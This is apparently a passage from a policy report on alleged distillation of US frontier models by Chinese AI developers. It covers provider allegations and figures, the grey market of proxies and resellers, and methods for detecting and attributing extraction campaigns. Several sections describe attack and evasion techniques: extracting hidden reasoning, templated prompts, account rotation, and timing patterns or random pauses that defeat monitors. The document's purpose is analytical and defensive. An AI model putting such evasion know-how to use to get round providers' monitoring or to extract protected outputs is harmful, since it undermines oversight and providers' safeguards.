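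At the end of October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed reports that the two companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. This is a press allegation and includes no figures. If it is correct, stricter monitoring at one provider moved some of the activity to another.

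OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had detected several campaigns during the year and was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a marked increase over the summer. In OpenAI's own tests, simulated attacks extracted hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

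*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) offers some evidence that such measures hurt the accused companies. It cites a person familiar with the matter who partly attributes a delay in Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, to better safeguards against distillation. The safeguards could only cause a delay if Z.AI relied on foreign models to some degree, so this supports the general accusation more than another provider count would. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The company also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week, so the safeguards had not stopped its work.

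### The figures compared

The table gives the main published counts. The second-to-last column shows the number of exchanges divided by the number of accounts and the length of the period, where the accuser has published both. Many of the published figures are minimums, such as "over 151 million", so the rates are rough.

| Accused company | Accuser | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Target |
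|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | – | Reasoning, grading |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | 3.4 million | Hundreds | – | Tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | – | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 | Claude's capabilities |
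| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | 850 at the peak | Reasoning traces, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | 23 million | Not given | – | Reasoning traces |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests only | Anthropic, September 2026 | Ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 | Answers for Kimi users, training data |
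| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | Not given | – | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu, trace cleaning only | Anthropic, September 2026 | Ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 282 | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | Not given | – | Reasoning, grading, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 | Coding sessions, training data |
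| Moonshot, in part | OpenAI, September 2026 | 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | Hidden reasoning |

These are the providers' own counts, and the periods they chose greatly affect how the companies compare. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges over three months and DeepSeek's over two weeks. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, less than twice DeepSeek's average of about 860,000. Moonshot averaged 250,000 a day, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000.

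The rates per account range from 2 to 850 exchanges a day. At Alibaba's peak, nearly 3 million exchanges passed through just over 3,500 accounts in one day, a pace that only software could sustain. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged about 6 a day per account, which would be light use for one person.

The low averages may be misleading, because the calculation treats every account as active for the whole campaign. Providers ban accounts and operators replace them, so the number in use on any one day can be far below the total. The campaign in the June letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If each active account had made 850 exchanges a day, the rate at Alibaba's later peak, about 750 of the 25,000 accounts could have carried that traffic on any one day.

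Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within the period of the later count, another 122 million took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the daily average in the letter. Either Alibaba greatly increased its activity after Anthropic had identified it, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba a lot of traffic it had missed at first. Anthropic does report that when it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group.

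Assigning traffic to a company also involves judgement. Anthropic says some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several organisations use the same resellers. A count for one company could therefore include another's traffic. Meanwhile, the transcripts SenseTime bought appear in Anthropic's logs as the original users' conversations, so a buyer can obtain a great deal of output without adding to its own count.

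### The replies from China

The Chinese government rejected the September advisory the day after it appeared. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports a fuller response from the commerce ministry. The ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

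The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. DeepSeek published its statement about its pretraining data before the 2026 accusations.

Good evidence supports the argument that distillation is common practice. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, many of which describe the practice openly. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce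 training material in languages other than Chinese. The fact that these researchers published their methods strongly suggests they did not intend to hide them.

This argument defends distillation better than it defends the conduct Anthropic alleges. Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, stolen payment details and customers whose requests were sent abroad without their knowledge, and the commerce ministry's reply does not address these. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Fortune (2026) raised the difficulty of separating theft from industry practice in February, and Chinese developers seem to differ on what is acceptable. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is absent from both September lists and has reportedly banned distilling rivals' models.

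Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but the documents that Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, nevertheless presents the practice as China's campaign and as one of the ways the Communist Party and Chinese developers try to overcome a shortage of computing power. The public record supports the claim that officials encourage the technique, but does not yet show that they direct the campaigns.

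Critics also point to what the accusers stand to gain. The commerce ministry described the advisory as an attempt to suppress competition, and the American companies' commercial interests also give grounds for suspicion. The accused companies sell cheaper rivals to Claude and GPT, or give them away. Anthropic has long supported export controls on advanced chips, which hold back those competitors, and in its February disclosure it cited distillation as a further reason for the controls. Osmonbekov (2026) connects the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's plans for a stock market listing and asks whether a leading AI company can defend its position at all.

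The listing gives Anthropic mixed incentives. An alarming count helps it win protection from the government, but also shows investors that competitors can copy the company's main product for the price of some queries. Commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to check the figures, but it does not show whether they might be too high or too low. A provider that wanted to appear secure would have reason to report fewer campaigns than it found.

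The two governments were somewhat closer in private than in their public statements. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

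## How distillers reach models they are barred from using

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI does not offer its API there. Chinese developers who want to query these models therefore go through a large grey market of intermediaries. Many of the market's customers are programmers, academics and hobbyists with no interest in distillation. The intermediaries remove evidence about who is sending a query and mix a distiller's queries with those of ordinary users.

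### The market for resold access

Most of this trade runs through proxy networks, which Chinese users call transfer stations. These are resellers that pass customers' queries to a provider through their own accounts and return the model's answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which most businesses do only one or two jobs. Some supply accounts, while others provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards. Proxy operators combine these into a service, and smaller resellers buy access from them wholesale. The trade is fairly open. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, an occupant of one Beijing office building said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models.

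Resellers charge far less than the official prices. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) cites a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Resellers can charge so little because they collect free trial credit, split flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, or use accounts opened with stolen cards. Some also cheat customers by substituting a cheaper model. Qian puts the usual price at 10 to 30 per cent of the official rate. At 10 per cent, the largest campaign Anthropic alleges would have cost about $2 million instead of $19 million, on the same assumptions as before.

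The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the market by scanning the internet for servers that run proxy software. Markovic (2026) reports in Help Net Security that the company confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 hosting networks, none of which held more than about 11 per cent of them. Shutting down the servers at any one hosting company would therefore remove only a small part of the market.

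A provider that receives a query from a proxy sees the proxy's location and account details instead of the customer's. It also can't trace the payment past the proxy, because the customer's payment is in the records of a Chinese payment company. Cryptocurrency payments are a partial exception because they leave a public record. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after new American models came out, but Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, could not establish why. Distillers would want a new model quickly, but so would many others. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that first impressions of Anthropic's Fable 5 filled Chinese social media as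 soon as it came out.

Proxies also make the number of queries per account less informative. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic later alleged that Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. Spread across 20,000 accounts, that would be only 32 a day per account, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could easily send.

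The proxy cannot hide the prompts, because the model has to process them. CNAS points out that providers can inspect the prompts even when they cannot trace them to a wider campaign.

### Clouds, shared accounts and relays

Some routes hide even the content of queries and responses from the company that developed the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell other companies' models through their cloud platforms, and a customer who uses Claude on Amazon's platform sends the request to Amazon. Amazon promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. CNAS concludes that the cloud company then has nearly all the evidence and the developer may have little or none. Cloud companies could look for distillation campaigns themselves, but they have less reason to, since they profit from offering many models and do not depend on any one developer staying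 ahead.

Aggregators, such as OpenRouter, give customers access to many companies' models through a single API. An aggregator can send requests under its own credentials, which hides the customer's identity and location from the provider. It can also divide one customer's requests among several companies, so each sees only part of the pattern. The aggregator could often identify the customer, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share what it knows. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said in its February memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

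The NSA, CISA and FBI also allege that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Sharing makes an account's query volume harder to interpret, because ten people on one account can look like a single automated user. Resellers also divide subscriptions among unrelated customers. Unusually heavy use may show that people are sharing an account, but it is weak evidence that any of them is distilling.

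Stolen credentials let a distiller pose as a real customer with a normal payment record and a history of ordinary use, whom the provider often already trusts. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. They were hacking other organisations rather than distilling, but the case shows how long a stolen key can remain useful. Legal action is slow and complicated. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

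A relay removes the unusual content that is the most distinctive evidence proxies leave. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude. Those users were doing real work, so their requests would not have had the repetitive wording of prompts written to collect training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected some users of particular coding tools and sent their requests to Claude, and that most of the accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic found both relays despite their ordinary content. However, a company could run a relay just to give its customers better answers, and the exchanges become distillation data only if the company trains on them.

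### Why bans move traffic

Banning an account does little harm to the business that supplied it. The first pool of accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that looked like home internet service, and the traffic moved to a second pool soon after Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba was probably using a supplier with several large customers. Such a supplier could lose thousands of accounts and still have its customers and its sources of new accounts.

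Qian estimates that the market can replace a banned proxy within hours. Operators also plan for bans, and CNAS found that one large relay service lists a "ban cost" alongside its operating expenses. Bans still raise prices and interrupt work, but customers who pay a small fraction of the official rate can afford a large increase.

Distillers can also move their traffic to another company's models. According to CyberInsider's account of the American agencies' advisory, the accused companies used central systems that distributed their requests and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one.

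Anthropic's most detailed account of displacement comes from its May 2026 investigation of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, access to AI models from regions where Anthropic does not operate. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned other AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the content of exchanges is not stored. The platform was not distilling Claude, but it depended on the same kinds of resellers that distillers use. Anthropic says the activity after the bans helped clarify its earlier findings.

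A provider protecting its model wants to end a distillation campaign quickly, whereas a body monitoring a treaty might learn more by letting it continue. Anthropic says it tries to attribute a group of suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time. When the same work reappears in a second pool of accounts, it can help with attribution by showing the provider that the two pools have a common customer.

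Commentators disagree about whether governments could do better than the companies. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects American efforts to have little effect because so many ordinary users fund the market. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers. Uren's argument is stronger for measures that don't reduce demand, since new sellers would have the same reasons to enter. A treaty requiring the state where the customers live to close the resellers could change this, but only if that state wanted to enforce it.

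A distiller can also own the reseller. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax does so through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The shell company's proxy service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but an ordinary reseller might offer the same selection, because Chinese customers do not need a proxy to use Chinese models. If Anthropic is right about the ownership, MiniMax would have access to conversations that its own staff did not start, and banning the shell company would not reveal that MiniMax was behind it.

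### When no one queries for distillation

Proxy operators can read and copy every question and answer that passes through their systems. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which handles the exchange as plain text before forwarding it. According to Qian, several Chinese developers say that operators offer cheap access mainly to attract customers and that the real profit comes from selling records of these exchanges.

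When Qian published this in May 2026, no one had verified that proxies were selling records systematically, although collections of Claude's answers of unclear origin were circulating online. Anthropic has since alleged that SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries. The allegation supports the claim that a market for transcripts exists, but the size of that market is unknown.

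Suppose a proxy serves 5,000 programmers who each send 50 queries a day for help with their own code. It records 250,000 exchanges a day, or 30 million in four months, slightly more than Anthropic's June letter attributed to Alibaba. The operator then sells the records to an AI developer, which trains a model on them.

A perfect detector of distillation queries would find nothing in this case, because nobody sent any. The provider might notice that someone was reselling its model and could estimate how many answers had passed through the accounts, but it would not see the later sale of those answers or the training on them. The seller and the buyer would hold the evidence of the treaty violation, and the seller may be hard to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not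 clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since closed.

An outside observer can infer little from the traffic, as Team Cymru's measurements show. Seventeen proxy servers sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought the amount sent could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the exchanges. Ordinary programming could produce a similar ratio, because coding tools often resend files and the earlier conversation with each new request. SCSP also cautions that using a relay does not show that a customer is distilling.

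A developer that buys transcripts as training data cannot choose the questions, and the experiments on small datasets showed how much careful selection can matter. The transcripts may also come from the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections sold by three services, and 11 failed a check of whether the advertised model was answering. Versions sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with 84 per cent for the official model. A developer that owns the proxy avoids this problem because it knows where each request went. It also gets real programming work, often with several attempts and a solution the user accepted, which would be expensive to create from scratch.

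### What a state service could add

No public evidence shows a state intelligence service running a distillation campaign, so any account of what one could add to the private market's methods is inference. That market already hides customers' locations and identities at low cost. A state's main advantages would be genuine identities, patience and legal power over resellers in its territory.

Private campaigns often depend on false names and stolen cards, which providers can look for. A state could instead work through real companies abroad, with real employees and bank accounts. It could also spread its queries over years, whereas a commercial developer needs results in time for its next model. A provider might then see several legitimate customers with moderate workloads and no sign of fraud. The state would still have to ask the model for whatever it wanted to learn, so the content of its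 queries could reveal the campaign.

The state would also face a trade-off over how to route its queries. A private network of genuine companies would be less likely to lose accounts to bans, but it would carry few queries from anyone else, so an unusual pattern would be easier to see. The commercial market carries many other customers' queries, which would help hide the state's. However, its accounts attract attention from providers, and an investigation of one customer can expose another, as when Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba used.

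A state could avoid this trade-off by demanding records from proxies that already serve its citizens. CNAS notes that some large Chinese proxies send traffic through state-linked telecom companies, and that Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services. The telecom companies would normally handle only encrypted traffic, so the proxy operators, who have readable copies, would be more useful. Nothing published shows that China has made such a demand. If China did, it could obtain millions of exchanges without opening an account or sending a query, and the provider's logs would contain only the programmers' original requests.

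## What a provider can observe and how it finds a campaign

For each exchange, a provider can record the account, its payment method, the network address, the time, the number of tokens and, unless a contract forbids it, the full text. The provider cannot tell from these records what the customer does with the answer. Providers therefore look for accounts that act together, check whether the accounts' query volume and prompts suit collecting training data, and then try to work out who is behind them.

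### Linking accounts to one operator

Account linkage starts from details that accounts share. Two accounts that pay with the same card probably have the same operator. If one of them shares a network address with a third account, the same operator may run all three. An investigator can follow such links from one suspicious account to thousands of others.

Anthropic reported in February that it had found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical usage patterns among DeepSeek's accounts. In September it described a case from its work on biological misuse. Logins to a recently created account came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller, and within days more than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude.

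A shared detail links accounts more strongly when it is rare. A shared card number is stronger evidence than a shared disposable email service, which thousands of strangers may use. Device records, such as a browser's settings, help mainly with consumer apps, because API queries usually come from software on a server. Mixing different types of account also weakens the links. Anthropic says Moonshot mixed account types across several access routes, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

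### Unusual usage

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to compare each account's usage with the price of its subscription. They also recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for throughput on the scale of a large business.

Providers that charge a flat monthly fee usually assume that most subscribers will use only part of their allowance. An account on a $200 subscription that kept up 850 exchanges a day, the rate at Alibaba's alleged peak, would receive about $3,200 worth of output in a month, or 16 times the fee, assuming, as before, 5,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens. An account with six exchanges a day, the average in Moonshot's relay, would receive only about $22 worth, so comparing the value of its output with the fee would not expose it.

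New accounts deserve attention because an operator who has just lost accounts to a ban needs replacements that can work at full capacity at once, while most customers build up more slowly as they write and test their software. Anthropic first applied a restriction on reasoning traces to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026 because abuse related to distillation was most concentrated among new accounts, according to its help page *Preserved thinking*. But a business that moves an existing product from another provider will also start at full volume, so high initial volume is a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it.

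### What the prompts show

Repeated prompt templates are among the clearest signs of a campaign in the content of queries. Anthropic's February disclosure gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and asks for conclusions backed by complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but the company describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

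A narrow focus in a customer's queries is weaker evidence of distillation by itself, since a company that makes tax software will mostly ask about tax. It is stronger evidence when the queries focus on a skill that AI developers in particular need, such as grading another model's answers.

Requests to repeat a model's hidden reasoning in a fixed format or translate it into other languages are a more specific sign still. Anthropic's September report describes both. Many students ask a model to show its working, but few customers need these outputs. The report also describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 trial requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Most trials failed, and a provider that logs failed attempts could treat such a burst as an early warning.

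Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that separate suspicious queries from acceptable ones, to catch these requests. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 (Xu Chao) on the defences Anthropic announced in October, gives the classifier's false-alarm rate as below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data. At 850 exchanges a day, an account that lasts two hours collects about 70, so a distiller would need roughly 14,000 such accounts to gather a million.

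Catching distillers also costs a provider money, because they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic.

### An example with 500 accounts

A campaign might use 500 accounts that each send 40 queries a day, of which 36 are ordinary programming questions and four follow one template. Over 90 days it would collect 1.8 million exchanges, 180,000 of them from the template. Each account would send as many queries as a busy programmer, and four similar questions a day would not stand out.

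The provider has a million active accounts, and on any given day one ordinary account in a thousand happens to send something close to the template. A search for the template returns about 1,000 of these innocent accounts along with the campaign's 500. The provider then checks when these 1,500 accounts start work. The campaign's software starts all 500 of its accounts within the same ten minutes each morning, when only 1 per cent of ordinary accounts start. If the 1,500 accounts were unrelated, about 15 would start in that window. In fact about 510 do, and only ten of those are innocent.

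This calculation assumes that template and schedule are independent among ordinary customers, which isn't always true. Three hundred students who open the same assignment at nine o'clock would form the same kind of cluster. To tell the students from a campaign, the provider would have to read the queries or compare payment and network records. Errors become more likely when the accounts share no such records.

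### Comparing queries with normal traffic

Early detectors examined one account at a time. PRADA, published in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measures how far each query is from the most similar earlier one. It then checks whether these distances follow a bell curve, as an ordinary user's tend to. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested PRADA on text and found it no better than chance. PRADA flagged 49.0 per cent of attackers and 51.6 per cent of ordinary users.

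Their own test looks at a window of traffic, which can come from one account or many. A small language model first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar meanings close together. The test then compares 1,500 incoming queries with samples of past normal traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In simplified form,

MMD² = S(window, window) + S(normal, normal) − 2 S(window, normal),

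where S is the average similarity between pairs of queries, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. If the window contains only normal traffic, all three averages are about the same. At 0.30 each, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. Queries written from a template resemble each other more than they resemble normal traffic. If S(window, window) rises to 0.45 and S(window, normal) falls to 0.28, the result is 0.45 + 0.30 − 0.56 = 0.19. To decide how large a result is suspicious, the provider compares many pairs of normal samples with each other and sets the alarm at a level that only 5 per cent of them exceed. It needs no examples of past attacks.

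Liu and colleagues built 14 test cases from four published methods of copying models. The attackers' queries were medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text taken from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from public collections of chatbot conversations, film reviews, news and similar material. The detection test wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal windows. It caught every window in which attackers sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7 per cent of windows in which they sent a tenth, and 59.0 per cent in which they sent a twentieth.

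When attackers sent a tenth of the queries, increasing the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised the detection rate from 4.8 per cent to 93.6 per cent on five of the test cases. The template also makes up a tenth of the queries in the example of the 500 accounts. One account would take more than five weeks to send 1,500 queries, while all 500 together send that many in under two hours. But the provider has to know which accounts to combine. If its million customers send 10 million queries a day and it pools them all, the campaign's 2,000 template queries are only 0.02 per cent of the total, far below what the test can detect.

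The reference sample also has to be free of attackers' queries. When these made up 5 per cent of it, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1 to 62.7 per cent. At 1 per cent, the false alarm rate did not rise, but the detection rate for windows in which attackers sent a twentieth of the queries fell from 59.7 to 31.0 per cent. A provider that had missed a large campaign could therefore treat it as normal traffic.

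A frontier provider would face harder conditions than these. In most tests, the normal queries came from a single kind of task, such as judging film reviews, while a general-purpose model's customers ask about almost everything. Several of the attacks also aimed to copy narrow classifiers, not to collect reasoning traces. More encouragingly for monitoring, hiding the attack made the stolen data less useful. When attackers chose queries that looked more like normal traffic, detection at a twentieth fell from 84 to 70 per cent, but their student's accuracy also fell, from 76.4 to 67.4 per cent.

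### Fingerprinting the software behind the accounts

Content tests may find nothing unusual in queries sent through a relay. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) links accounts using only when each query arrived and when its answer finished. A campaign with many accounts needs software, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to decide which account sends the next query. Khilar shows that different kinds of dispatcher leave different patterns.

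Take eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program sends a query, waits for the answer and sends its next query through another account. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number stays fairly steady, because a program that finishes on one account soon starts on another. With 40 independent customers, the number busy at once would vary much more. Khilar measures the difference as

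R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of queries that account i has in progress, N is the total for the group, and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a number fluctuates. Independent accounts have an R of about 1. If each of the eight programs is busy 80 per cent of the time and chooses accounts at random, R is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2. Dispatchers that work through a fixed list of accounts leave a further trace, since every account ends up with almost the same number of queries.

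The method works best after another alarm has identified part of a campaign. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits. Khilar tested this on a small model with 742 simulated accounts, then added simulated campaigns to three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts. For four kinds of group, the method ranked a member above an unrelated account 92 to 100 per cent of the time after 20 minutes.

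One of those four groups represented a legitimate company that spread its own work over ten accounts, and the method found them as readily as it found a campaign's, because timing can show that accounts share software but not why they share it. A good ranking can also produce a list with many mistakes. In an earlier run, Khilar took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign contained, and 72 per cent of them belonged to the campaign for one common dispatcher but only 29 per cent for another.

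Searching without any known accounts was much less successful. Khilar's search for a simulated campaign among every account on Chutes failed in all three hours, but it found 46 real accounts that each completed 183 to 191 queries in an hour, nearly all to the same model. Counts this similar would almost never occur by chance. Nobody outside the service knows who runs these accounts, and using them this way may be entirely legitimate there.

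Some ways of running a campaign produce exactly the same timing as independent customers, and Khilar proves that no timing test can tell them apart. In simulations on the Chutes traffic, this kind of concealment barely slowed the campaign when each account had a generous query limit. When limits were tight and the campaign could run few programs at once, it ran at only 55 to 61 per cent of its normal speed, which a state prepared to wait could accept.

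A provider can also delay the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second and check whether queries from other accounts then start late too. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate how often chance alone would produce the same result. In Khilar's tests, groups that switched accounts after each query gave results that chance would match at most once in 2,000 tries. However, random pauses of about two seconds between a customer's queries hid the effect.

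### From accounts to an organisation

Investigators find the first accounts through a classifier or a shared payment card, use other links and timing to find more, and then look for signs of who runs the campaign. Much of Anthropic's evidence about who ran the campaigns is request metadata, the technical details that accompany each query. The company says it used this metadata to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

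Developers sometimes reveal that they are distilling a model by also using it for the engineering work. According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. This is stronger evidence of distillation than any traffic pattern, because it shows how the developer used the answers. It can also reveal training on purchased transcripts. A careful state programme could avoid this mistake by using a model on its own computers for the engineering work.

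Metadata that points to a named researcher is good evidence of who used an account, but weaker evidence that the researcher's employer ordered its use. Outsiders also have to take much of this evidence on trust, because Anthropic describes the kinds of records it used and reports high confidence in its conclusions but has not published the records.

### What providers no longer have

Investigators can search only what the provider has kept. Under a zero-retention contract, a classifier can still check each exchange while the model processes it, and the provider can keep billing and timing records. But investigators can't go back and reread the exchanges after finding a new clue. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this requires some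 record of what customers asked.

Time limits have a similar effect. If a provider deletes text after 30 days and discovers the 500-account campaign on day 90, it can read only 600,000 of the 1.8 million exchanges. It will also have lost the text from the opening weeks, when an operator is most likely to make mistakes.

A provider could keep embeddings instead of text and still run Liu and colleagues' test, although a strict contract might forbid that too. Anthropic considers some data retention necessary to identify misuse. But keeping more data increases the risk to customers. The exchanges in Anthropic's distillation cases included names, email addresses and passwords, which a longer archive would expose to theft or misuse.

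### Making answers less useful for training

Providers can also reduce what a distiller learns from each exchange, which raises the number of exchanges it needs. Anthropic gives API customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and provides the full version only in encrypted form. On several recent models, only the original account or one linked to it can reuse the encrypted reasoning, so distillers cannot easily move it to new accounts after a ban. Xu reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce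 AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says this figure refers to reasoning tokens. If each query now yields that much less, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many queries to collect the same amount of reasoning, and would be easier to notice. But Anthropic can only measure the distillers it knows about, and a student model that scores 71.8 per cent may be good enough for some purposes. Hiding the reasoning also does little against distillers who want Claude to grade answers or write practice tasks. The US agencies suggest that providers also subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would harm any wrongly suspected customer too, and the agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect such measures.

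## What detection rates are plausible

If a careful operator removes the links between its accounts, the provider has little evidence except the queries themselves. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar measured how often monitoring works in that situation. The study is one independent researcher's work on public data, but providers have published few success rates for their own monitoring. Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the 74 that failed.

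### How the test worked

The ordinary queries came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as one account, divided the traffic into weeks, and replaced 50 ordinary accounts with campaign accounts. The campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. A typical user sent the same number, so query volume did not distinguish the campaign accounts. Most campaigns asked maths problems from a published training dataset.

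Khilar developed the monitor on about a year of traffic, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. A detector nearly always performs better on the data used to develop it, so the results from these later weeks deserve the most weight.

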